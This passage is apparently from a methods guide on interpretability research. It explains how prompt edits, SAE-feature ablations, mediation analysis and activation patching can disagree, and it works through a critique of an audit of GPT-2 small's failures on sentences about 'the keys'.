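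Editing text can create the missing combinations, such as Russian in Latin letters and English in Cyrillic. But a model has been trained on little text of either kind. If it fails often on both, the most likely reason is that the text is unfamiliar, so the result is weak evidence about whether language or alphabet causes the failures.

Other properties can't be separated even by editing. A logic puzzle that requires more deductions also requires the model to keep track of more intermediate results, so the claim has to name both properties. Researchers can still use the claim to predict which puzzles the model will fail, and use ablation to test whether the feature contributes to those failures, but neither result would justify labeling the feature with only one property.

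## When prompt edits and internal interventions disagree

Suppose that replacing Arabic names with English ones cuts a model's failure rate on logic puzzles from 60% to 10%, but keeping the Arabic names and lowering the feature on them to its level on English names cuts the rate only to 45%. Both experiments can be sound, because the prompt edit measures the total effect of the names, while the internal intervention measures the effect of one feature at one layer.

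### What each test changes

Swapping a name in the prompt changes the activations at that token in every layer, and at every later token that attends to it. An internal intervention changes only what the model computes after the chosen layer.

An intervention can also produce activations that no prompt would. Guo and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, a model's behavior on ordinary prompts doesn't determine the effect of such a change. Two networks could give the same outputs on every prompt in a dataset, yet the same ablation could change their outputs in opposite ways. In their experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which activations varied between similar prompts. But they compared at most eleven prompts at a time, whose activations can vary along at most ten of the thousands of possible directions, so a larger set would cover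 more of them.

### The four outcomes

In this table, "no change" means that the confidence interval lies close to zero.

| Prompt edit | Ablation | Best reading | Rival explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer failures | Fewer failures | The property causes failures partly through the feature | The two fix different prompts by different routes; the ablation disrupts the model in general | Apply both together, and measure how much of the edit's effect passes through the feature |
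| Fewer failures | No change | The property causes failures by another route | Other features do the same job; wrong layer or tokens | Ablate related features as a group; copy all the activations at that layer from the edited prompt |
| No change | Fewer failures | The feature causes failures, but its label is wrong or incomplete | The edit left the feature active; the edit fixed some prompts and broke others; general disruption | Measure the feature on the edited prompts, and read the prompts that the ablation fixed |
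| No change | No change | The feature accompanies failures without causing them | Both tests were too weak; either of two causes is enough | Make a change that should certainly have an effect, then compare prompts of equal difficulty |

The prompt edit and the ablation can both reduce failures for unrelated reasons, so it helps to compare which puzzles each one fixes. Suppose a model fails 50 of 100 puzzles, the edit fixes 20 of them, and the ablation fixes 15. If the names cause failures partly through the feature, most of the 15 puzzles fixed by the ablation should be among the 20 fixed by the edit. Two unrelated fixes would share only about 6. Another check is to ablate the feature in the edited puzzles. If that removes as many failures as it did in the original puzzles, most of the feature's harm doesn't depend on the names.

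A researcher should expect the result in the second row if the feature is an input feature, one that responds to the names but has little influence on the output. The property causes failures even so, and the finding about names still holds.

The result in the third row often comes from a bad label, such as "legal language" for a feature that really detects numbered clauses. Rewriting a contract in plain language but keeping the numbers would leave that feature active, so the edit would not reduce failures even though ablating the feature does. An edit can also have two effects that cancel out, such as when plain language removes the original problem but makes the question vaguer.

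### How much of the effect passes through the feature

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences use mediation analysis to split a treatment's effect into the part that passes through a chosen variable, called the mediator, and the rest. Here the treatment is the property and the mediator is the feature. The analysis needs four failure rates, which the researcher obtains as follows.

1. Run the original and edited prompts, and record the feature's level on each matching token.
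2. Run the original prompts again with the feature set to its levels from the edited versions.
3. Run the edited prompts again with the feature set to its levels from the originals.
4. Score all four sets of responses with the same rule.

Write $F(w,m)$ for the failure rate, where $w$ is 1 if the prompt has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The value of $m$ shows which version supplies the feature's level, again with 1 for the version with the property. Suppose the results are

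$$F(1,1)=60\%,\quad F(1,0)=45\%,\quad F(0,1)=30\%,\quad F(0,0)=10\%$$

The total effect of the property is $F(1,1)-F(0,0)$, or 50 points. There are two ways to measure the part that passes through the feature:

$$\text{lowering it in the original:}\quad F(1,1)-F(1,0)=15$$

$$\text{raising it in the edited version:}\quad F(0,1)-F(0,0)=20$$

*Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls these the total and the pure natural indirect effect. The rest of the property's effect is 35 points if the feature stays at its low level and 30 if it stays at its high level. In both cases, the two parts add up to the whole effect of 50 points (15 + 35 and 20 + 30).

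The two answers differ because the feature matters less when the rest of the property's influence is present. The size of the difference is the mediated interaction, for which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula:

$$F(1,1)-F(0,1)-F(1,0)+F(0,0)=60-30-45+10=-5$$

A negative value would arise if, on some puzzles, either the feature or the names' other effects alone were enough to cause failure. The model would still fail those puzzles with the feature lowered, and raising the feature in the edited versions would make it fail those too. Raising the feature multiplies the odds of failure by 3.9 when the names are English but by only 1.8 when they are Arabic, so the gap isn't just a result of failure rates being capped at 100%.

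It makes sense to report both figures as a range, "15 to 20 of the 50 points". The interaction is hard to measure because, with 1,000 puzzles and one response per condition, its standard error is about 2.8 points before any reduction from pairing. Even a true value of −5 points could easily fail to reach significance.

Setting the feature to zero everywhere measures how much of the property's effect would remain if the feature were off in both versions. This amount may not match either of the figures for the rest of the effect.

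### When the direction of the test decides the answer

The gap between the two directions can be much larger. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes one circuit that needs two components together to produce its output, and another in which either component is enough to produce it. The table below applies these cases to failures.

| | Worked example | Both causes needed | Either cause enough |
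|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Original, feature lowered | 45% | 10% | 60% |
| Edited, feature raised | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Edited prompt | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Effect of lowering the feature | 15 points | 50 points | 0 points |
| Effect of raising the feature | 20 points | 0 points | 50 points |

If failure requires both the feature and something else about the names, lowering the feature removes the whole effect and raising it does nothing. If either one is enough to cause failure, lowering the feature does nothing, and a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly rule out the feature as a cause.

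The middle column also shows why the effects measured in separate tests shouldn't be added together. Raising the feature alone has no effect, and neither does adding the names while the feature is held low, but doing both raises the failure rate by 50 points. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats a medical example of this from Judea Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and then works with it to fight a disease, but neither works alone.

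### Comparing the feature with everything at that layer

When the edit works and the ablation doesn't, the effect may not pass through the layer and tokens that the researcher chose. The researcher can test this by copying all the activations there from the edited prompt into the original. If copying everything at the name tokens lowers failures only from 60% to 58%, hardly any of the names' effect depends on those activations alone, so it isn't surprising that one feature there doesn't show it. If it lowers failures to 20%, the feature's 15 points are part of a 40-point effect at that site.

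In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) recommend this comparison for any internal intervention, because copying the whole state involves no training and shows what the network itself transmits at that point. If the two prompts line up token by token, copying the state at every token in one layer reproduces the edit's full effect. Copying the state at a single token may not, because later layers also use the states at the other tokens.

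Changing part of the state can have a larger effect than changing all of it. In a movie-review task, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction so that copying the activations along it would make Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, give the other review's answer. At the last layer, copying along that direction moved the model's preference three times as far as replacing the entire review. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can exceed the whole only if the remainder has the opposite effect. Training for a bigger effect favors such parts. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess disappeared.

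An SAE's features overlap, so their effects need not add up in this way, but the comparison still works. Ordinary SAE features are not trained to change the output, but a researcher who tests thousands of them and keeps the one with the largest effect is also selecting for effect size, and may well find a similar excess.

### An intervention that works by a different route

Even an effect of exactly the right size can be misleading. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example, adapted from an argument in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023). In the example, a layer has only three activations, and the network outputs the sum of the second and third. An output of 1 is a failure and 0 is a success. Prompt A has the property, and prompt B is the edited version of A.

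| Coordinate | On A | On B | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Distinguishes the prompts, but the output ignores it |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Could change the output, but stays at zero on both prompts |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Carries the real difference to the output |

Now suppose an SAE has a feature that combines the first two coordinates equally, with the direction

$$d = \frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Its level is $d\cdot x$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ on A and 0 on B, so it tracks the property perfectly. Its contribution to A is $\sqrt{2}\,d = (1,1,0)$. Adding this to B gives

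$$(0,0,0)+(1,1,0)=(1,1,0)$$

and the output rises from 0 to 1. Subtracting it from A gives

$$(2,0,1)-(1,1,0)=(1,-1,1)$$

and the output falls from 1 to 0. By the mediation calculation, the feature accounts for the entire effect in both directions, with no interaction and nothing left over. Copying the whole state from A to B also gives an output of 1, so the feature's effect isn't suspiciously large either.

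Yet the feature contains none of coordinate 3, which alone determines the output when the network runs normally. The feature gets its signal from coordinate 1, which has no effect on the output, and passes it on through coordinate 2, which is normally inactive. Subtracting the feature from A pushes coordinate 2 to −1, a value it has on neither prompt. This cancels coordinate 3's effect on the output but leaves coordinate 3 itself unchanged.

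Copying coordinate 1 or coordinate 2 alone from A to B doesn't change the output, but copying coordinate 3 alone changes it to 1. In a real model, a researcher can compare the effects of raising the feature with the effects of the names in later layers. If both cause failures in the same way, they should shift many of the same later features.

The example depends on treating the three coordinates as separate parts of the network. Makelov and colleagues point out this weakness in their own version, and Lamsiyah and colleagues' numbers have it too. The same network can also be described along the perpendicular axes $(1,1,0)$, $(1,-1,1)$ and $(-1,1,2)$. In that description, the feature's direction carries the difference, the second axis doesn't affect the output, and the third is dormant. We can't tell from the arithmetic alone which description is right.

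This question can sometimes be answered in real networks. Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, finishes sentences in which Mary and John visit a store and John then gives milk to someone. The correct ending is "Mary". They trained a direction in the space of one layer's 3,072 internal units to reverse the model's preference for "Mary". The layer compresses those units into 768 numbers before passing them on, so at least 2,304 dimensions of that space can't affect the output, whichever axes are used to describe it.

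| What they copied from a sentence with the names in the other order | Share of the preference for the right name removed |
|---|---|
| All 3,072 units | −8% |
| The trained direction | 46.7% |
| The trained direction without its ignored part | 13.5% |
| The ignored part alone | 0% |

Copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right answer, but copying along one direction removed nearly half of it. Most of that effect disappeared when the ignored part of the direction was left out, even though that part has no effect on its own. A direction trained in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, passed the same check. Copying along it removed 140.7% of the preference, and 127.5% without the ignored part. This is somewhat reassuring because many SAEs work on the residual stream.

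Researchers still disagree about what such cases mean. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation and would take well-supported cases as evidence of real causal structure that normally goes unused. On either view, a route that is unused on the failing prompts didn't cause those failures.

### Training an internal edit to imitate a prompt edit

The mediation procedure is hard to apply to long responses because the model's responses to the two prompts diverge as it writes, so their tokens no longer correspond. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by keeping the response fixed. They take a response the model has already written, append it to each version of the prompt, and compare the next-token probabilities at every point in the response.

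Each prompt described a real dispute and asked whether the person who wrote the description was in the wrong. The prompt edit added a sentence in which the user suggested that the writer was in the wrong. This lowered the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B-it from 76.2% to 72.6%, and that of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B from 72.3% to 62.5%. A keyword search followed by manual checks found that only 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses explicitly acknowledged the suggestion, though the search could have missed some.

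The researchers then trained a small network to change the activations at a middle layer so that the model, given one version of the prompt, would produce the token probabilities it has under the other. They scored it by

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{D}$$

where $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions under the two prompts, and $\mathcal{L}$ is what remains after the internal edit. For DeepSeek, recovery was 47.8%. When they trained the network to reproduce the other prompt's activations instead, it matched the activations better but recovered only 20.4%. For Gemma, training on the activations made the predictions worse than no edit at all. Getting closer to the edited prompt's activations is therefore no guarantee of getting closer to its behavior.

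A network trained to imitate an effect could produce it in a way that the model doesn't, as in the three-coordinate example, so the researchers used the network only to suggest where to look. They estimated how much the change at each token contributed to the effect. Many of the largest contributions came from the final question and from "filler" such as line breaks, indentation and punctuation. Few came from words like "Analyze" that seem relevant to the reasoning.

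Im and colleagues tested this on the original model by copying its own activations at those tokens from one prompt's run to the other's. This recovered 16.2% of the difference for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, between 2.3 and 8.1 times as much as copying activations at the same number of random tokens. This is good evidence that some of the suggestion's influence passes through these tokens. But more than 80% of the difference remains, so calling the share "substantial", as they do, is generous. The trained edit scored higher, but it could change every token and use routes the model doesn't normally use, so its score doesn't show that more of the influence passes through the middle layer.

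These percentages describe token probabilities across the whole response, and much of the difference may be in wording. In one example, the patched model became more likely to write that it would "determine" whether the author was wrong than that it would "choose". To find out how much of DeepSeek's 9.8-point loss of accuracy passes through these tokens, researchers would have to let the patched model write its own answers and then score them. The recovery formula also averages the results of adding and removing the suggestion, so it would hide a difference between them like the one in the worked example.

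The approach could work with an SAE instead of the trained network, by setting selected features to the values they take under the other prompt. Karvonen and colleagues found that reading SAE features didn't help an agent predict what a prompt edit would do. But in this approach, the researcher already knows what the edit does and uses the model's internals to trace how its influence passes through the model.

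### Edited images and steered features in a driving model

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* measures both how SAE features respond to input edits and the effect of steering those same features. Its driving model receives a camera image, the car's recent motion and the intended route. The researchers edited only the image and kept the other two inputs fixed. They produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. These included 193 in which a green light turned red, 145 with an added pedestrian and 46 with an added stop sign. For each edit, they recorded the change in every SAE feature and in the planned path.

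Strengthening the features that rose with these three kinds of edit tended to increase braking, but the tendency was weak. A feature's response to an edit and its steering effect had the same sign 61% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, so the response to the edit accounted for only about 3% of the variation in steering effects. The alignment is far too weak to predict the effect of steering any particular feature, although the paper calls it "consistently positive".

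Differences between the experiments may explain part of the mismatch. The researchers measured steering in the 64 scenes where each feature was naturally most active, and most of these were not the edited scenes. A feature for red lights is likely to be strong in those scenes already, so the car may have little braking left to add. Some image edits also went wrong. In one, the editor inserted a stop sign in an odd place and deleted several parked cars, so any change in the features could be due to the missing cars.

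The researchers also compared each feature's steering effects with its associations with braking and sharper turns in unedited scenes. Across 270 features, the correlation between the two measures was 0.434 for braking and −0.289 for the sharpness of turns, so features that accompanied sharper turns tended to make the path straighter when strengthened. The braking correlation is higher than the one for image edits, but it covers a different set of features, so it doesn't show that associations in unedited scenes are a better guide than image edits.

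Turning the light red while holding a feature at its level from the green-light image would test whether the feature carries the red light's influence. If the planned path then included less braking than when the feature was free to change, part of the red light's effect would pass through that feature. The study also evaluated planned paths without letting the car drive them, so its results don't show how the effects would build up as each action changed the next image.

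### When the property is enough and when the mechanism matters

A company that controls its prompts may only need the finding about the property. In the worked example, it could replace names with neutral ones before sending each puzzle to the model, then put the originals back in the answer. If neutral names work as well as English ones, this removes all 50 points of the effect, whatever mechanisms produce it, while lowering the feature removes only 15. Rewriting prompts also doesn't require access to the model's activations.

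Flagging risky prompts for human review requires even less, because the flag only has to predict failure. A property or feature that merely accompanies hard questions can do that, but the correlation may not last. If the company starts receiving easy questions that activate the feature, or hard ones that don't, the flag will become less accurate even if the model hasn't changed.

The mechanism matters more when rewriting isn't possible, for example because the names are the point of the task, or when someone wants to repair the model itself. Suppose an engineer fixes the three-coordinate network by permanently subtracting the feature. This works on A and leaves B alone. But it fails on new prompts where coordinates 1 and 3 no longer occur together:

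| New prompt | Output before the repair | Output after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| $(0,0,1)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(2,0,0)$ | 0 | −1 |

On the first prompt, the feature is inactive, so the repair does nothing and the failure remains. On the second, there is no failure to fix, and the repair pushes the output to a value it never had before. Tanyel and Ayvaz raise the same concern about developers' safety edits, warning that an edit trained to suppress a behavior may leave the model's own mechanism for that behavior in place.

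The same applies to using a feature as an alarm inside a deployed model. An alarm on coordinate 1 would work for A and B but miss the failure on $(0,0,1)$, which an alarm on coordinate 3 would catch. Shruti Joshi and colleagues argue more generally that different uses require different degrees of certainty about what a feature represents. They say a simple classifier requires the least, steering requires identifying the right group of features, and editing a model's knowledge requires identifying the individual features.

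Anyone who plans to use the feature to repair the model or warn of failures should therefore first measure how often the model fails on prompts where the feature is active without the properties that usually accompany it, or where those properties are present without the feature.

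## A published audit followed from start to finish

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ranked SAE features by how strongly they correlated with GPT-2 small's failures. The top feature had a strong correlation, and its label suggested an explanation. They wrote the explanation down and tested it, but the results didn't support it. The main run took about twenty minutes on a laptop.

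### The task and the first result

The task is indirect object identification, the same one Makelov and colleagues used. GPT-2 has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the keys to" with "Mary". This is a popular test case because Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out much of how GPT-2 small does it.

A program generated 300 prompts, drawing one of eight objects at random for each. GPT-2 continued each prompt by three tokens, choosing the most likely token at each step. A response counted as correct if its first word was the recipient's name. The model got 239 prompts right, or 79.7%.

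Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi then ran a public SAE with 24,576 features on the activations at layer 8 of the 12-layer model. They averaged each feature's activation over the last three tokens of the prompt. If a prompt ends "gave the keys to", those tokens are "the", "keys" and "to", so the ranking could easily pick up features that respond to the object.

The audit compared each feature's activation on failed and successful prompts using Cohen's $d$. After a Holm correction, 146 features differed significantly, and 105 had a $d$ above 0.8 in either direction. Feature 17,491 came first, with a $d$ of 2.93 and an average activation 56 times as high on failures as on successes. Its public label is "cryptographic keys".

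None of the prompts involved cryptography, but the feature was active on the 45 in which someone hands over "the keys" and on no others.

| Object | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | 45 | 42 | 93.3% |
| Seven other objects | 255 | 19 | 7.5% |

These counts are enough to reproduce the feature's statistics almost exactly. The last column of the next table shows the statistics after replacing the feature's activation with 1 for every prompt that mentions the keys and 0 for every other prompt.

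| Statistic | Feature 17,491 | Marker for "the keys" |
|---|---|---|
| Average on failures, divided by average on successes | 56 | 55 |
| Cohen's $d$ | 2.93 | 2.91 |
| AUROC for predicting failure | 0.839 | 0.838 |

On these prompts, the feature indicates little more than whether the word is present, and searching for the word would have predicted failure equally well.

### What the random draw already establishes

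The program drew objects at random, so the keys prompts differ from the others in names, places and sentence patterns only by chance. This makes the comparison a randomized experiment on the prompt, even though nobody edited any prompts. The wording therefore caused the gap in failure rates, which is 86 percentage points (95% interval roughly 78 to 94).

The cause is the phrase "the keys" in this kind of sentence. The experiment doesn't separate the phrase's meaning from its plural form or from the phrases that usually follow it.

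It also doesn't separate the feature from anything else that the word changes inside the model. Across the 300 prompts, the feature was active whenever the prompt mentioned the keys and inactive otherwise, so getting one without the other requires an intervention inside the model.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's first explanation gave the feature a causal role. According to this explanation, GPT-2 has learned a direction for cryptographic keys, and the phrase "the keys" activates it. The activation then interferes with the later steps that determine who receives the object, so the model names the wrong person.

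### Removing the feature

To test this, they subtracted the feature's contribution from the activations at every token and reran the 45 prompts about keys. The method was sound because it left the SAE's reconstruction error in place and set the feature to zero, its usual value when the object is something other than keys.

After the ablation, accuracy went from 3 of 45 (6.7%) to 2 of 45 (4.4%), a net change of one prompt, which is too small to show that the ablation did harm. But accuracy didn't recover. If the feature alone had caused the excess failures, the model should have got about 42 of the 45 right without it, and the 95% interval for accuracy after the ablation reaches only about 15%.

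Accuracy on the other 255 prompts didn't change, but the feature was barely active on them, so there was almost nothing to remove.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that the feature is not a "sufficient cause" at this layer. Strictly, the ablation shows that it wasn't necessary for most of the failures. Testing whether it is sufficient would take steering, which they didn't try.

They give three readings of the result and don't choose between them:

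- The damage comes before layer 8, and the feature is active only because the model has read the word "keys".
- Several features share the causal role, so removing one doesn't change the outcome.
- The right place to intervene is an earlier layer.

The first and third readings are compatible, and earlier work on the task suggests what they would require. GPT-2's layers are numbered from 0 to 11. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. According to Makelov and colleagues, the heads that suppress the repeated name are in layers 7 and 8. Wang and colleagues found that the main heads that copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence are in layers 9 and 10. If the layer-8 SAE reads the activations just before that layer runs, as others in the same release do, the ablation took place before the copying. Any damage done before the copying would have to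 be in the information that the copying heads receive.

The second reading has some indirect support. A classifier that predicted failure from feature 17,491 alone had an AUROC of 0.839, and adding features didn't improve it (0.838 with the top five, 0.837 with the top ten). The extra features probably repeat the same information about keys, in which case the ablation left most of that information in place. Other SAEs have spread information this way. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 study of the same model and task, SAEs trained on task prompts split a single attribute, the order of the two names, across ten or more features.

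A fourth possibility is that the feature contributes to the failures but too weakly to change the first word. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained a separate SAE on GPT-2 small and found features that respond to particular names as recipients. Removing one of them lowered the right name's lead over the other name by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where that feature's name was the answer. After Munigety removed 15 such features together, the model still ranked the right name higher on 98% of prompts. A score that records only right or wrong would have missed most of this effect. Such a score could also miss an effect on the keys prompts if some other word leads the recipient's name by several logits.

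Munigety also found that more selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. This is weak evidence because it covers only ten features, but it is another reason not to expect the top-ranked feature to be the most influential.

### The other controls

The second control compared the SAE with the raw activations. A classifier using the 768 activations at layer 8 predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.929, compared with 0.927 for the top 100 SAE features and 0.933 for all 24,576. The figure for the top 100 may be slightly too high, because those features were selected using the same 300 prompts. The SAE made the signal easier to name but no more predictive. This control does not test whether the feature causes failures.

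For the third control, they repeated the audit with five random seeds, including the original one, each producing its own set of 300 prompts.

| Result | Original seed | All five seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 79.7% | 79.7% to 85.7% |
| Failure rate with "the keys" | 93.3% | 75.0% to 93.3% |
| Top feature | 17,491 | 17,491 once, 7,536 twice, 10,960 once, 19,149 once |

The original set had the lowest accuracy and the highest failure rate with "the keys". In the other four sets, the failure rate with "the keys" averaged about 83%, which is a better estimate for new prompts. The word still has a very large effect, since accuracy with the other objects stayed between about 92% and 96%.

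The feature's top rank was much less stable. The three other features that ranked first also had large values of $d$ in the original run. If all four mainly respond to the word "keys", their scores should be nearly equal, and small differences between sets of prompts would determine their order. The changes in rank would then be weak evidence about which feature matters, but they would make singling out 17,491 arbitrary.

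Finally, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi dropped the 45 keys prompts and ranked the features again. Only 5 features remained significant, down from 146, and the largest $d$ fell from 2.93 to about 1.40. Part of this drop comes from having only 19 failures left instead of 61, which makes any difference harder to detect. Still, most of the features on the original list seem to have tracked one phrase. The two researchers report that they found no clear explanation for the remaining failures.

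### What the model wrote instead of the name

The first explanation relied on the assumption that GPT-2 named the wrong person, but the paper never reports the model's output on the 42 failed prompts. The scoring rule would also count "the" or "his" as a failure. The released files include a sheet of the model's predictions, so checking them should take a few minutes.

There is good reason to suspect "the", because in ordinary English "the keys to" often begins a longer phrase, such as "the keys to the car". A model that wrote "John gave the keys to the car" would have produced a sensible sentence without mixing up Mary and John.

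Other studies show how much the scoring rule can matter on this task. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names and found that GPT-2 small gave the correct one a higher probability 99.3% of the time. The correct name's average probability was just 49%, which leaves room for another word to rank first. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders*, the model was right about 91% of the time when the correct name had to beat every other word, and about 99% when it only had to beat the other name.

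The gap was much wider in OLMoE, a larger open model that Xu (2026) tested in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*. OLMoE ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but the right name was the top word on only 58.6%, because words such as "the" or punctuation marks outranked both names on most of the other prompts. For GPT-2 small, Xu reports that the right name was the top word on 13% of prompts and ranked above the wrong one on 57%. Both figures are far below the other studies' results for the same model, so the details of the setup evidently matter too.

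One of Munigety's tests also suggests that the model can still pick the right name when a prompt mentions keys. The test replaced the usual places and objects with new ones, and "key" was one of the seven new objects. The right name's average lead over the other name fell only from 3.73 to 3.47 logits. If the seven objects were equally common, the right name would still lead by about 1.9 logits on the key prompts even if "key" caused the whole fall. But those prompts said "a key" instead of "the keys", and the published 3.47 is an average over all seven objects.

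In the audit, feature 10,036 was more active on successes than on failures, averaging 2.75 and 1.19 respectively. It responds mainly to words such as "to" and "unto", and its label is about offering something to others. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi cautiously interpret it as a sign of the model's normal method for finding the recipient. Its lower activity on failures would also make sense if GPT-2 reads "the keys to" as the start of "the keys to the car". An easy check would be to compare the feature's activity on the keys prompts and the other prompts.

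### Tests that would settle more

The audit included none of the following tests, so these are proposals. They are in order of roughly increasing effort.

1. **Score the names against each other.** For each keys prompt, record the probability of the right name, the other name and the top word. If the right name beats the other one on nearly all 45, the model can still identify the recipient. Repeating the ablation with these measurements would also reveal effects too small to change the first word.

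2. **Swap the object within the same sentence.** Replace "the keys" with other objects in the 45 prompts, and put "the keys" into the rest. The random draw already shows that the phrase matters, but careful swaps could show why. "The tickets" often comes before "to the", while "the gloves" is plural and usually doesn't. If tickets cause failures and gloves don't, the likely cause is the way the phrase continues.

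3. **Compare "piano keys" with "car keys".** This would test the feature's label, which looks too narrow. Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts SAE features, has a similar label for a feature at layer 6, "terms associated with encryption and security keys". But the tokens that this feature promotes include "stroke", "chain" and "stone", which complete "keystroke", "keychain" and "keystone". For a layer-11 feature, Neuronpedia has one label about encryption and another about keys in general. If 17,491 responds equally to both kinds of key, "keys" is a better label. If "car keys" activates it fully but causes few failures, having the feature active isn't enough. People rarely hand over piano keys, so "piano strings" would be a useful control for the oddness of the sentence.

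4. **Ablate the correlated features together.** The obvious group is 17,491, 7,536, 10,960 and 19,149, after checking that all of them respond to "keys". Matched random groups should serve as the comparison. If accuracy recovers only when the whole group is gone, that supports the second reading.

5. **Intervene at an earlier layer.** Before picking another feature, copy all the activations at the object's token from a version of the sentence about a book, one layer at a time. If this restores the right answer at layer 3 but not at layer 8, the information has already moved to other tokens by layer 8, and no feature at the object's token there can account for the whole effect. The same SAE release covers every layer, so the search for a feature could then move to layer 3.

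6. **Steer on prompts about books.** Add feature 17,491 at the level and on the tokens where it appears in the keys prompts, and do the same with random features of matched strength. If only 17,491 makes the model fail, it can cause this failure even though it isn't necessary for it.

All six tests should use more than one sentence pattern. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the name features stayed active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 logits to 0.42.

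### Wording the finding

Editing the property in the prompt changes the failure rate, but ablating the feature does not. This suggests that the property affects failures by another route, which the audit doesn't identify. The feature could still play some role, because the audit tested one feature at one layer and counted only whole answers. The results don't justify the summary "a cryptography feature makes GPT-2 confuse people's names", because the label is doubtful, the ablation didn't support the causal claim, and nobody has shown that the model confused the names.

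An accurate report could put it like this:

GPT-2 small failed to continue with the recipient's name in 42 of 45 generated sentences about "the keys", compared with 19 of 255 about seven other objects. A program chose the objects at random, so the phrase caused the difference. In four more sets of sentences, the failure rate with "the keys" averaged about 83%. One SAE feature at layer 8 was active on exactly the sentences that mentioned the keys, but removing it changed the number of failures from 42 to 43. We have not established what the model wrote instead of the name, or which part of the model produces the failures.
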